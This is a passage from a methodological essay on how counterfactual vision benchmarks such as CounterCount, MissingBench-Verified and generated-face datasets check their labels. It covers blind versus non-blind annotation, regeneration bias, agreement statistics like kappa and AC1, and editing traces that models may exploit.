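In a side experiment, Vo and colleagues used code to draw rectangles as a closer comparison for the leg-counting task. LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small VLM, told pictures of four rectangles from pictures of five correctly 65.5% of the time. On mammals with four or five legs it was right 49.7% of the time, no better than chance, and it answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal. Both tasks use the same counts, so something else in the pictures must explain the difference. The likely reason is the model's familiarity with animals, though legs are also harder to make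 out than rectangles on a plain background.

Alam trained models on simple code-drawn pictures of birds and four-legged animals, with leg counts that were correct by construction, and then tested them on the VLMBias animals. Before the training, two versions of the open model Qwen2.5-VL got none of the VLMBias animals right. Afterwards, the smaller version scored up to 34.6% and the larger one up to 22.2%. Both still counted the legs of ordinary animals almost perfectly, so they hadn't just learned to add one. They also saw no edited photographs during this training, so they are unlikely to have learned to recognise traces of editing. In the pictures they got right, they most likely counted an extra leg that was really there.

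## Counting benchmarks of 2026: blind labelling and regeneration until approval

Two later benchmarks use the same kind of picture as VLMBias, but their makers checked the edits differently. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) had reviewers compare each edited image with its original, and regenerated any pair that failed until it passed. Wang and colleagues had two people label each image without knowing the intended label, and kept it only if both gave that label and accepted the picture's quality.

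| | CounterCount | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers per image | Not reported | Two |
| Do they know the intended label? | Apparently yes | No |
| What happens after a rejection | A new image | The image is dropped |
| Edited images: made, rejected, kept | Not reported, not reported, 554 | 936, 426, 510 |
| Agreement between reviewers | Not reported | Not reported |

### Comparing each edit with its original

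CounterCount contains 554 pairs of images, such as an ordinary rabbit and the same rabbit with four ears. The pairs cover 379 subjects in 17 categories, from mammals and landmarks to currency symbols. Google's Nano Banana generated each ordinary image, then edited it to change the number of one part, with instructions to keep the viewpoint, lighting and background the same. Some edits add several parts and others remove some, so a model can't do well by adding one to the usual number, as it could on VLMBias.

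Reviewers confirmed the counts in both pictures. They also required the pictures to look realistic, make sense and show the edited part clearly. Alzahrani and colleagues give no more detailed rules for rejecting a pair.

Seeing both the original and the edited picture helps a reviewer notice unwanted changes. If the editor gives a cat two extra tails but also moves it to a different sofa, a reviewer who sees only the edited picture can't tell that the sofa has changed. But a reviewer who compares the two can easily see that the tails have changed without counting them. If the editor adds only one tail, a hurried reviewer may still accept the picture as a cat with three tails. Asking reviewers to confirm a count can also lead to the kind of mistake that ImageNet's annotators made when they said yes to labels they would not have chosen themselves.

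A later step may have caught some of these mistakes. People drew boxes by hand around the changed parts so that the researchers could study where models direct their attention. Someone trying to draw a box around a tail would probably have noticed if it was missing.

### How repeated attempts let errors in

If the makers of a benchmark regenerate every failed pair until it passes, every subject ends up in the set, including those the generator almost never gets right. Suppose there are 100 subjects, and the generator succeeds nine times in ten for 80 of them and one time in twenty for the other 20. The reviewer accepts 90% of good images and 5% of bad ones, as in the earlier examples.

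| Procedure | Images kept | Wrong labels among them | Residual label error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per subject | 67 | 1.3 | 2.0% |
| New attempts until the reviewer accepts one | 100 | 10.8 | 10.8% |

For the hard subjects, bad images outnumber good ones by 19 to 1, so slightly more than half of the images the reviewer accepts are bad. With one attempt per subject, only about two of the 20 hard subjects end up with an accepted image. With unlimited attempts, all 20 do, but about ten of those images have the wrong label.

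A subject that the generator can't draw enters the set only if the reviewer makes a mistake. A reviewer who accepts 5% of bad images has a 19% chance of making that mistake within four attempts, the number Vo and colleagues allowed, and a 40% chance within ten. For a reviewer who accepts 20% of bad images, the chance within ten attempts is 89%. Reviewers may also become more lenient after rejecting the same subject many times, which would raise these figures.

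Regeneration reduces one kind of selection bias because the generator's weaknesses have less influence on the mix of images. Human filtering left VLind-Bench with far more pictures about some areas than others, whereas every category in CounterCount has between 30 and 40 pairs. But regeneration also allows more label errors among the hard subjects. Limiting the number of attempts would keep some of those errors out. If researchers also published the number of attempts for each pair, users would know which labels to recheck first.

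### A blind count by 25 people

Alzahrani and colleagues also collected good evidence about how many wrong labels got through. On the crowdsourcing platform Rapidata, 25 people answered the counting question for each image. They saw the image for at most 25 seconds and chose among four numbers, which always included the usual number and the intended one. The labelling was blind, but the researchers used it to measure human accuracy, not to remove images.

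The majority chose the intended label for 97.5% of the 554 edited images and another number for the remaining 14. In a separate group, who read a warning that some images were altered, the majority chose the intended label for 97.8% and another number for the remaining 12. Some of these images may be labelled correctly but have parts that are hard to count, like the legs of a spider. The remaining label error is therefore probably no higher than 2.5%, unless most participants made the same mistakes as the reviewers. This is well below the 10.8% in the example above, so either the reviewers were stricter or the generator was better than the example assumes.

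Offering only four options could hide a few errors, because participants could not answer "none of these". If the true number was not listed, they had to pick a wrong one, which may have been the intended label.

Participants first had to pass a trial with ten images, six of them edited. The trial kept out careless participants, but it also taught the others to expect strange counts. This may be why the warning made so little difference, although Alzahrani and colleagues attribute the small effect to people counting what they see with or without a warning.

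Label errors on this scale can't explain the main result, a drop in the average score of 16 models from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the edited ones. They could affect the ranking, though. Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6% on the edited images and Qwen3.8-27B scored 62.1%, a difference of 14 images. Correcting seven wrong labels would erase Gemma's lead if, on each of those images, Gemma gave the intended label and Qwen gave the true count.

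Errors may also be more common for some kinds of edit. The models gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of the images with a part removed, but for only 22% to 36% of those with a part added. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that missing parts are easier to overlook. But if the editor failed to remove a part and the reviewer didn't notice, a model that counted correctly would also give the usual number. Reporting the human results separately for additions and removals would show whether this happened often.

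### Two annotators who don't know the answer

Wang and colleagues used blind labelling to decide which images to keep. Their benchmark tests whether models do better after seeing a few example images with correct answers. It covers the number of legs, the colour of animals, the shape of traffic signs, the direction an object faces and the position of one object relative to another. The original set has 650 ordinary and 510 counterfactual images.

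Two in-house annotators worked separately. For each image, they read the question, chose from the answer options in the same way as the models would, and judged the picture's quality. The edited animals could have from one to five legs, so the annotators couldn't work out the intended label from the species. If either annotator chose an answer other than the intended label or objected to the quality, the researchers dropped the image, and no third person settled disagreements.

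The written rules are much more specific than CounterCount's. Annotators rejected images with an unclear, hidden or cropped object, visible editing seams, sudden changes in texture, or too much blur to judge. For the leg pictures, they also rejected animals whose legs ran together with no clear boundary between them. For direction, they rejected mixed cases, such as a person standing half turned away but looking at the camera.

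| Changed property | Candidates | Kept | Rejected | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs | 302 | 110 | 192 | 36.4% |
| Relative position | 208 | 80 | 128 | 38.5% |
| Direction | 158 | 80 | 78 | 50.6% |
| Animal colour | 135 | 120 | 15 | 88.9% |
| Sign shape | 133 | 120 | 13 | 90.2% |

The round numbers in the "kept" column probably reflect a cap of 40 images per answer. For direction, the researchers planned 100 edits facing up and 100 facing down but list only 158 candidates, so the annotators may have stopped once they had 40 of each. Such a quota works somewhat like regeneration, because hard properties end up with nearly as many images as easy ones.

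The shares don't show how often the annotators disagreed, because they combine rejections for wrong answers with rejections for poor quality. The 192 rejected leg pictures could include many failed edits, where both annotators counted four legs instead of five, or many ambiguous pictures, where one counted four and the other five. Publishing both answers for every rejected image would let readers tell the two apart.

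The number of wrong labels that survive depends mainly on whether the two annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose each accepts 90% of the good leg pictures and miscounts 3% of the bad ones in exactly the way that produces the intended label. If their errors are independent and they accept 36.4% of the candidates, as reported, the 110 kept pictures most likely contain no wrong labels (0.15 on average). If the second annotator repeats half of the first one's mistakes, the kept pictures contain two or three wrong labels.

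Blind labelling should keep false acceptances rare, because a miscounted image is accepted only if the miscount matches the intended label. A hanging tail could still mislead both annotators.

The models' answers provide some independent support for the labels. Gemma-4 31B gave the intended number of legs for 21.3% of the counterfactual animals without examples and for 70.1% after 16 examples. The examples were balanced across the different numbers of legs, so the model couldn't have reached 70.1% by always adding one leg. Many of the pictures therefore probably show the intended number.

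The annotators may not have been truly blind. Wang and colleagues write that applying this procedure to the original dataset did not change which images they retained. Apparently they had already selected the images in an earlier inspection, and the blind check confirmed every choice. Such complete agreement is surprising for 1,160 images, because the check would have removed about 23 if each annotator had made mistakes on only 1% of them. If the annotators had also done the earlier inspection, they may have remembered some of the images.

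### Why the ordinary images are generated too

Wang and colleagues compare models' scores on counterfactual images, such as animals with an altered number of legs, with their scores on ordinary ones. If the ordinary images were photographs and the counterfactual ones came from Gemini, a model might do worse on the counterfactual ones because generated pictures look slightly unusual. It might also learn from the examples that a picture with a generated look has an unusual answer. The researchers therefore had Gemini draw the ordinary images as well, or redraw them from existing datasets, and reduced all images to the same size.

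The annotators also filtered the ordinary images the same way. Redrawing can spoil an ordinary picture too, for instance by hiding one of a horse's legs behind another. If they had removed unclear pictures only from the counterfactual group, the remaining counterfactual animals might have been easier to count than the ordinary ones, and the models' bias would have looked smaller than it is. The published rejection figures cover only the counterfactual images, so it isn't clear how many ordinary ones failed.

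Some differences between the groups remain. An edited picture has usually gone through Gemini at least twice, once to make the ordinary version and once to edit it, so it may carry more traces of generation. In the direction task, every object that faces up or down is edited, so a model that recognises edits could rule out the other four directions.

In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) mixed sources instead. Their PriVE-Bench has 256 counting pairs based on 178 originals, 128 from the web and 50 from image generators. They wanted the variety of real photographs and the control that generated images allow, but acknowledge that editing may leave traces models can use. They describe the review only as filtering and quality control. Eight models averaged 83.1% on the original counting images and 17.0% on the edited ones. The first score suggests that most of the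 original images' labels are right, but it doesn't test the labels of the edited images.

### Unanimity and easy pictures

Requiring both annotators to choose the intended label favours pictures that are easy for people. Suppose every candidate has the right label, but half are clear pictures that 95% of people would count correctly, and half are debatable ones that only 60% would. Two independent annotators would both get a clear picture right 90% of the time and a debatable one 36% of the time. Clear pictures would then make up 71% of the kept set, and the expected accuracy of new people would rise from 77.5% to 85%.

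The two annotators score 100% on the kept images by construction, so their answers can't serve as a human baseline for the models. A baseline would require new people, like CounterCount's 25 per image. Its absence matters little for Wang and colleagues' main result, which compares the same models with and without examples on the same images. It would matter for a claim that people find altered animals easy to count and models don't.

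### How often independent judges differ

Two other studies from late 2026 measured how often people disagree about generated images. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image generators respect prompts that rule something out, such as "a non-wooden bench". To check its automatic scoring, the study had 36 annotators label 600 images, with three annotators per image. For each object and each statement in the prompt, they answered a positively worded yes-or-no question ("Is the bench wooden?"). They didn't see the expected answers, but they saw the prompt, so they could work out what the image was supposed to show.

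All three annotators agreed on 88.3% of the affirmative statements but only 70.2% of the negated ones. When three people split on a yes-or-no question, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so a random pair would differ on about 8% of the affirmative statements and 20% of the negated ones. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.73 for affirmative statements and 0.60 for negated ones.

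Elfatairy and colleagues conclude that negation is harder for people as well as for models. But part of the gap may arise because the affirmative group includes easier questions. It contains 2,249 items, far more than 600 images with two or three statements each could supply, so it probably includes the questions about whether each object is present. People can usually see whether there is a bench more easily than whether it is wooden.

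Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, asked annotators for a more difficult judgement. They studied image generators that draw something the prompt mentions but doesn't ask for. Given the prompt "The coach is as fierce as a tiger", for example, one generator put a tiger on the team's emblem. Two annotators independently decided whether the thing appeared and, if it did, whether it suited the prompt, was a harmless addition or spoiled the scene. They could give a borderline image two labels. Even so, they shared no label on 588 of 2,841 images (20.7%).

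Much of the disagreement was about interpretation. Kappa was 0.86 for whether the thing appeared, but 0.70 for the choice among the four main labels. One prompt described a woman wondering what her absent cat was doing, and the image showed a framed photograph of a cat. One annotator thought this was a fitting way to show an absent cat, while the other thought no cat should have appeared. In 266 of the 588 cases, one annotator considered the image correct and the other faulty.

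The share of images with no common label ranged from 10% for prompts that ruled an object out to 32% for prompts about what a character believed or remembered. The low figure for ruled-out objects suggests that negation alone doesn't make an image hard to judge.

Annotators should usually agree on leg counts, since counting legs is closer to judging whether an object is present than to interpreting a tiger on an emblem. However, candidate images for a counting benchmark include many half-formed legs, which could cause disagreement. If two annotators differed on 8% to 20% of Wang and colleagues' 936 candidates, disagreement would account for about 75 to 190 of the 426 rejections. The rest would be images that both annotators considered wrong or poor.

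Huang and colleagues released the 588 disputed images separately, with both annotators' labels. Including these images in their estimate of how often generators make this kind of mistake changed the rate by at most four percentage points for any type of prompt. If the makers of counting benchmarks did the same with their rejected images, others could test models on the debatable ones and see how much the filter had changed the scores.

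## MissingBench-Verified: essential parts removed from real photographs

Most of the counting benchmarks change the number of parts in a generated picture. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) instead removed parts from real photographs, one at a time, choosing parts as essential to the object as engines are to an aeroplane. Each of the 452 items has a photograph, an edited copy without the part, and a question about whether the part is visible. The intended label for the edited copy is "not visible". The original is a control, because the part should still be visible there.

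The items come from only 175 photographs, all from Wikimedia Commons. Of these, 77 supply one item each, and the other 98 supply 375 items between them, with a different part missing each time. Google's Nano Banana 2, a generative editor, made 289 of the edits (64%). People made the other 163 (36%) by hand with an online eraser called cleanup.pictures.

An earlier version of the benchmark had 118 images, and one sentence described the human check as filtering out failed or unnatural edits. The current version gives the annotators' instructions and the exact rule for rejecting an edit, so readers can estimate how much the check could miss.

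### When an edit had to go back

Three annotators each judged all 904 images, edited and original, in shuffled order. They knew some images were edited but not which ones. For each image, they read the name of a part and chose one of three answers: clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The models later got the same question and options. The annotators also rated signs of digital editing from 1 (none) to 5 (obvious).

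An item went back for re-editing if at least two of the three annotators did any of the following:

- They said that the part was visible in the edited image, clearly or barely.
- They gave the edited image a 4 or 5 for signs of editing.
- They said that the part was not visible in the original.

This happened to 21 items, which the researchers re-edited until they passed. A photograph fails the third condition if the part was hard to find from the start, and re-editing can't fix that. Some of these photographs may be among the 12 of 464 items that Guo and colleagues left out without giving a reason.

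The wording of the question makes false acceptance less likely. It names the part, so an annotator who tends to agree with whatever a question suggests would say the part is visible, which counts against the edit. ImageNet's question made false acceptance more likely, because a yes added the image to the set.

A failed edit is released only if at least two of the three annotators overlook the part that is still there. Suppose that 5% of the edits they saw had failed, about the share that was sent back, and that each annotator overlooked the part in a fifth of those. The 452 released items would then contain two or three wrong labels if the annotators made these mistakes independently, and about five if all three always overlooked the same parts.

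Wang and colleagues' annotators rejected 46% of their candidates, ten times the share rejected for MissingBench-Verified. Erasing a part may be easier than adding a leg. But the MissingBench researchers also picked the photographs by hand and probably discarded the worst edits before the annotators saw them. This earlier selection could favour parts that can be erased cleanly, such as one seen against an empty sky.

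Shuffling the images also did not fully blind the annotators. A photograph with four removable parts came up eight times, with the question about each part asked once on the intact photograph and once on an edited one. An annotator who remembered answering "visible" the first time could therefore guess the second answer. At an average of 4.3 seconds per answer, all 904 images take about 65 minutes, so anyone who worked through them in one sitting would have seen the intact version recently. This may help annotators find unwanted changes, but it makes their task easier than the one the models got.

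### Nine models in October 2026

Guo and colleagues tested nine models on 3 and 4 October 2026. The models answered "not visible" on 40% to 70% of the edited images and answered 94% to 100% of the originals correctly. The annotators reached 97.6% on the edited images and 100% on the originals. Anthropic and OpenAI already had more capable models, so the scores don't show what the best systems could do.

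The researchers asked the same question twice because another experiment also began with it. The table shows how often each model answered "not visible" on the edited images in each run, and how often its two answers for an image matched, counting "clearly visible" and "hard to see" as the same answer.

| Model | First run | Second run | Same verdict both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.1% | 71.0% | 94.2% |
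| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 60.4% | 58.4% | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.2% | 57.1% | 93.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.0% | 47.1% | 84.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.9% | 44.9% | 94.5% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 46.2% | 46.0% | 77.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 45.1% | 45.1% | 84.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42.7% | 43.8% | 89.2% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro (438 items) | 39.7% | 43.6% | 77.4% |

Five wrong labels would move a score by at most 1.1 points, so label errors on the scale estimated above can't explain why the models do so badly. They could change the order in the lower half of the table, where several models are within two points of each other, but running the models a second time could change it too.

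Items that share a photograph add more uncertainty. If all items were independent, a score of 50% would have a standard error of 2.4 points. If the items from each photograph were always all right or all wrong, the standard error would be at least 4.3 points. The actual standard error should be between the two.

Guo and colleagues also compared items from photographs used once with items from photographs used several times. Seven of the nine models did better on the first group and two did worse. The largest difference was 7.8 points, which could easily be chance because the first group had only 77 items.

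### A human score with a floor

The 97.6% score comes from the same three annotators who decided which edits were sent back, so the filtering rule partly determines it. Every released edit has at least two "not visible" answers out of three, so the majority is right on every item and accuracy across all individual answers can't fall below 66.7%, however unclear the images are. The same minimum applies to the originals.

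The score is still informative within those limits. The remaining 2.4% amounts to 32 or 33 of the 1,356 answers about edited images, each on a different item. All of these answers were "hard to see" rather than "clearly visible". The annotators who disagreed may have seen a faint remnant of the part or been hedging, but apparently no annotator saw a part that the editor had plainly left in place.

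New annotators would probably score a little lower on the same images. Suppose that 90% of the edits are clear and 99% of people would answer "not visible" for them, while the other 10% are debatable and only 70% would. Three annotators judge every edit and drop those in which at least two of them see the part. They would score 97.6% on the remaining edits, while three new people would score 96.7%. Some debatable edits survive only because these annotators happened to answer "not visible", just as some ImageNetV2 photographs passed because of lucky votes.

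A one-point drop matters little while the best model is 27 points behind, but it would matter if a model reached 97% and someone claimed it had matched people. Guo and colleagues call the human rates an "upper reference".

The other differences between a fresh panel and the original annotators could be larger. New participants, like the separate group who counted legs for VLMBias, could each see a photograph only once, either intact or edited. They also wouldn't need to rate signs of editing, which the models' prompt didn't mention. That task encourages people to search each picture for a missing part.

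### Why kappa is 0 when AC1 is 0.95

Guo and colleagues report a Gwet's AC1 of 0.95 for agreement on the edited images. They don't report kappa, which would be about 0 for the same answers.

If two annotators each answer "not visible" on 97.6% of the edited images, and their answers are statistically independent, they agree with probability 0.976² + 0.024², or 95.3%. Kappa's estimate of chance agreement is the same sum, so kappa is 0.

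Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives a similar example. Two raters put 118 of 125 cases in the same category and disagree on the other 7. Their agreement is 94.4%, but pi, a statistic closely related to kappa, is −0.029. Gwet shows that kappa must be 0 when every case has the same true answer, if raters make independent mistakes and are equally accurate on both kinds of case. The edited images are all meant to have the same true answer, "not visible".

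AC1 has the same form as kappa but uses a different estimate of the chance agreement *p*ₑ:

$$p_e = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\pi_k\,(1-\pi_k)$$

Here *q* is the number of answer options and *π*ₖ is the share of all answers that went to option *k*. Two people can agree by chance only if at least one of them is guessing, and with two options a guess produces agreement half the time. Gwet estimates how often someone guesses as 4*π*(1 − *π*), where *π* is the share of answers that went to one of the two options. This estimate is 1 if the answers split evenly and 0 if everyone always gives the same one. The estimated chance agreement is half of it, or 2*π*(1 − *π*).

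For the edited images, this puts chance agreement at 2 × 0.976 × 0.024, or 4.7%, compared with 95.3% under kappa. AC1 is therefore (0.953 − 0.047) / (1 − 0.047), or 0.95. The appendix to *MissingBench-Verified* doesn't specify whether the researchers counted two options or three. With three, chance agreement is 2.3% and AC1 still rounds to 0.95.

The result changes if the originals are included. On those, all the annotators said that the part was visible, so about half of the pooled answers are "not visible" and half are not. (The table treats "clearly visible" and "hard to see" as one answer.)

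| Images | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited images only | 95.3% | 0 | 0.95 |
| Edited images and originals | 97.7% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The kappa of 0 is reasonable as a measure of whether the annotators' answers distinguish some edited images from others. If all the edits worked, the images don't differ in this respect, and the few dissents are noise. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) instead treat low kappas of this kind as a paradox that biases the estimate.

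The AC1 of 0.95 means that the annotators nearly always gave the same answer. Careful annotators would agree this often, but three people who answered "not visible" every time without looking would get an AC1 of 1. The pooled kappa rules this out, because people who don't look can't tell edited images from originals. It doesn't show whether the annotators checked for the part itself or for signs of editing, since an annotator who answered "not visible" at every sign of editing could also get a high pooled kappa.

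According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, AC1 and kappa values are not comparable, and the usual verbal labels for kappa, such as "substantial", don't apply to AC1.

The reported AC1 adds no information to the 97.6%, because the re-edit rule allows at most one dissent per released edit. That means 32 or 33 items have a two-to-one split and all the others are unanimous. On a split item, only one of the three pairs of annotators agrees, which fixes the average agreement at 95.1% to 95.3%, AC1 at 0.95 and Fleiss' kappa at about −0.02. Any set that passed this rule with at least one dissent would have a kappa below 0, however good the annotators were.

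The annotators' first answers, from before the re-editing, would be more informative. If annotators dissented independently 2.4% of the time, we would expect fewer than one of the 452 items to get two dissents, yet 21 items went back for re-editing. Either the annotators tended to see the leftover part in the same images, which would suggest they were looking properly, or most of the 21 went back because the editing was too obvious. Guo and colleagues don't report how many items went back for each reason.

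### What the original photographs control for

A model might answer "not visible" for reasons other than a missing part. The part may be tiny, for example, or the model may not know its name. The original photographs test for this because the part is still there. The models got at least 94% of the originals right, so such problems can't be common, and a model that answers "not visible" on 70% of the edits must be responding to something in those images.

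But high scores on the originals don't show that the models detected the parts. A model that always answered that an aeroplane has its engines, regardless of the picture, would score 100% on the originals and 0% on the edits.

One of the experiments lacks this control. The researchers gave each model a made-up report that an "external object detector" had not detected the part. When a model received this report after its first answer, its share of "not visible" answers on the edits rose by 6 to 30 points. The researchers never gave the report with an original, where it would have been false. The same rise would appear whether a model accepts any report or re-examines the image and detects the gap, so this is weak evidence that the labels are right.

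Real detectors can't check the labels either. At a low confidence threshold, the detector OWLv2 found the part in 92.7% of the originals but also in 87.2% of the edited images. At a high threshold, it correctly found nothing in 94.5% of the edited images but found the part in only 17.0% of the originals. In the earlier version, it mistook the hole where water comes out of a drinking fountain for the drain holes that the editor had removed.

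### Traces of the edit

Another weakness of the originals as controls is that they are unedited. Annotators rated signs of editing at 2.8 on average for the edited images and 1.4 for the originals. The averages don't show how much the ratings overlapped, but a gap of this size suggests that annotators could often spot an edit. The rule allowed noticeable edits, since an image rated 3, 3 and 5 passes.

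An annotator who notices a smear on a car door where the handle should be can work out that the handle is gone. The label "not visible" is still correct, but a photograph of a car built without a handle wouldn't contain that clue. Part of the human lead over the models may come from such clues.

Models may also pick up traces of editing. Guo and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the internal state of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, to separate edited images from originals. The probe scored a random edited image above a random original 87% of the time at the model's first layer and 94% at the best layer, where chance is 50%. The model's own answers, given without reasoning first, separated the two groups only 83% of the time.

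This could mean that the model registers the missing part but fails to report it. The researchers tested this by training probes on small regions of the image. A probe scored 72.7% on the region that had contained the part and 73.4% on a region far away from it. A missing door handle shouldn't be detectable in the opposite corner of the picture, so the probes were probably detecting a change that the edit made to the whole image. Nano Banana 2 redraws the entire picture, and most edited files differ in resolution from their originals (one went from 450 to 1,024 pixels on each side). The researchers had matched the image sizes before training the probes, but resizing can also leave traces. They conclude that the probes may be detecting the edit rather than the missing part.

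Traces of editing can also raise a score. The researchers computed the average difference between the model's internal states for edited and original images, then added it to the model's state while it was answering. On 179 pairs, correct answers on the edits rose from 27.9% to 65.2%, while mistakes on the originals rose from 2.8% to 21.8%. Average accuracy across the two groups rose from 62.6% to 71.7%. This gain could occur whether the added signal represented a missing part or just an edited file. A company that trained a model on similar pairs could also improve its score without teaching it to notice missing parts.

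Comparing the two editing methods could show whether the generative editor causes the signal. An eraser should leave distant parts of the picture mostly unchanged, so if the generative editor is the cause, a probe on a distant region should do much worse on the 163 manual edits. Guo and colleagues don't report results by editing method for the probes, the models or the annotators, but the released data list the method for each item. With 289 generative and 163 manual edits, a difference of about ten points between the methods would be distinguishable from chance.

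A better control would also ask about a part that remains in the edited photograph. *VB* (Tripathi, 2026) tests whether models can determine what is visible in a photograph by combining a small change to the image with a small change to the text. Here, a model would be shown the car without its door handle and asked one question about the handle and another about the headlight, which is still there. If it answered "not visible" to both, it would be reacting to the editing. The 98 photographs with several items already supply the images and the names of the parts, so someone would only have to check that each edit left the other parts unchanged.

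### The 73 items that every model missed

All nine models gave a wrong answer on the same 73 edited images, or 16% of the set. If their mistakes were independent, we would expect less than one such image. The models may have an especially strong prior that the removed part is present, or the gap may be hard to notice. Some labels may also be wrong, since wrong labels are concentrated among the items that all models miss, as in ImageNet-D. Five wrong labels would be 1% of the whole benchmark, but 7% of these 73 images if all five were among them.

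Wrong labels here can't change the ranking of the nine models, because correcting one adds the same amount to every score. It is hard to believe that all 73 are wrong, since at least two of three annotators saw no part in each case, but even then Gemini 3.8 Flash would rise only to about 86% and MiMo v2.6 Pro to about 56%. The corrections would matter more for a model with a much higher score.

Much of an audit could use existing data. The second run would show which of the 73 items all nine models miss again, which matters because GLM 5.3 FlashX and MiMo v2.6 Pro each changed their verdict on more than a fifth of the images. The photograph labels would show whether the 73 come from many scenes or a few recurring ones. The researchers could also count how many of the 73 are among the 32 or 33 edits on which an annotator answered "hard to see". About five would be expected if those edits were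 spread evenly, so a count of twenty would be a reason to doubt the labels.

The release also includes the models' written reasons for every item, which are useful to an auditor. If the reasons from five different companies' models all mention a second mirror on the far side of the car, the auditor knows where to look, but if each describes a mirror of a different colour in a different place, the descriptions are probably made up. The reasons can also show that a model found a part missing but wrongly attributed this to something other than the photograph. In the earlier version, one model cropped a picture of an aeroplane, and the crop clearly showed that the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) was missing, but the model attributed this to its own cropping.

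Four other pairs are worth checking, whether or not they are among the 73. Guo and colleagues left them out of the probe experiments because they "lack a pixel-difference region", without explaining why. The comparison may have failed for technical reasons, but the editor could also have removed nothing from the photograph.

After that, new annotators should look at the 73 edited images without having seen the originals. They should be able to zoom in, take as long as they like and mark the part if they find it. Mixing in 73 edits that most models got right, with similar parts removed by the same methods, would hide which images are suspected. It would also provide a comparison. If the annotators find leftover parts in six of the suspected images and none of the others, the models were right about those six.

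## Generated faces: labels that rest only on annotators' perception

Some benchmarks label generated faces with annotators' opinions about age, ethnicity or whether two pictures show the same person. No record could confirm these labels, because a generated person has no date of birth, ancestors or identity outside the pictures. If nine annotators think a generated woman looks East Asian, a tenth can only add another opinion. Labels for visible features can still be checked. For example, if an annotator miscounts the legs on a generated dog, someone else can look at the picture and correct the mistake.

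Researchers use generated people mainly to test models for bias. In photographs, race and gender often correlate with other factors, such as age, clothing or lighting, so it is hard to tell which of them affects a model's output. With a generator, researchers can try to change one factor at a time.

### Identity by vote

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, tested whether face recognition systems, which decide if two pictures show the same person, work equally well for different groups. They made their test set in five steps:

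1. A classifier guessed the race and gender of 100,000 faces from EG3D, a GAN that draws each face from a list of numbers. From these guesses, the researchers worked out how to change the numbers so that a face looks, for example, more female.
2. They generated 1,000 random faces and made six versions of each: a White, a Black and an East Asian man and woman.
3. One annotator chose 300 of the 1,000 whose six versions looked realistic and matched the intended groups. An algorithm then picked 100 that differed in shape, which left 600 faces.
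4. The researchers varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of each face, for a total of 10,200 pictures.
5. They formed 12,000 pairs meant to show one person and 36,000 meant to show two people of the same race and gender.

The labels came from annotators' judgments, not from the intended identities. Nine annotators rated each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" (0) to "likely different" (1). The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings and averaged the other five. They labeled the pair "same person" if the average was 0.3 or less and "different people" otherwise.

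If all five middle answers are "possibly same" (0.25), the pair counts as one person. If two of the five are instead "not sure" (0.5), the average rises to 0.35 and the pair counts as two people, even though most annotators leaned toward "same". The benchmark then counts it as an error if a system matches the two faces. Liang and colleagues report that thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4 gave the same overall trends.

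They also describe the annotators as consistent, because the nine answers about a pair had a median standard deviation of about 0.3. But choosing at random among the five options would give about 0.35. The average of nine answers that vary this much is more stable than a single answer, with a standard error of roughly 0.1, but a new panel could still change the labels of many pairs near the threshold.

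Three research systems made the fewest errors on White faces, as measured against these labels. One system did much worse on Black women than on any other group when the two pictures differed in pose, and all three did worst on Black men when the pictures differed in age. These systems are several years old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

The annotators could have caused part of the gap. People recognise faces from their own group more easily, and the researchers couldn't ensure that the annotators came from different parts of the world. If most annotators found Black faces harder to tell apart, the labels for those pairs would be less reliable and the systems would appear to make more errors on them. However, the annotators' answers showed no statistical differences between the groups, which makes a large effect less likely.

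A bigger problem is that face recognition, at a passport gate for example, has to establish who someone is, regardless of whom they resemble. Liang and colleagues mention that the best systems outperform expert face analysts on real faces. If such a system disagrees with nine online annotators about two photographs of real people, the system may be right, and identity records can show whether it is. Generated faces have no such records, so the annotators are right by definition. Their votes are better suited to studying how a model judges people by their looks, and *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) reused the faces to test CLIP in this way.

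### Labels from the prompt

*SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2024) took its labels from the prompt instead. For "a photo of an Asian female doctor", the intended label is "Asian, female". Stable Diffusion generated images in sets meant to differ only in the people's attributes, such as twelve doctors covering six races and two genders. The benchmark tests whether a model searching for "a doctor" returns some groups more often than others.

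The researchers generated over 5.4 million pictures, too many for people to inspect, so three automatic filters selected the sets. The table shows what happened to the 104,000 sets that varied race and gender.

| Filter | What it tests | Sets left |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Whether CLIP finds each picture similar enough to its prompt and to the rest of its set | 13,147 |
| Unsafe content | Whether a classifier considers the pictures safe for work | 13,035 |
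| Detectability | Whether CLIP picks the intended gender for all 12 pictures and the intended race for at least 9 | 7,936 |

People helped set the thresholds for the last filter by labelling 100 sets for each pair of attributes. They also checked 1,200 pictures that had passed the first two filters, 100 for each combination of race and gender. They judged 90.8% of these correct. In another 5.2% they couldn't tell the person's gender, often because the person faced away.

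The researchers report that the last filter raised the share of correct pictures to 97.5%, the average of 99% for men and 96% for women. But the supplement to *SocialCounterfactuals* gives the same two percentages for the precision of CLIP's gender detection on 1,138 pictures, the number left from the 1,200 after removing those whose gender people couldn't tell. If the 97.5% comes from this comparison, it covers only gender, and only in pictures where people could tell the gender.

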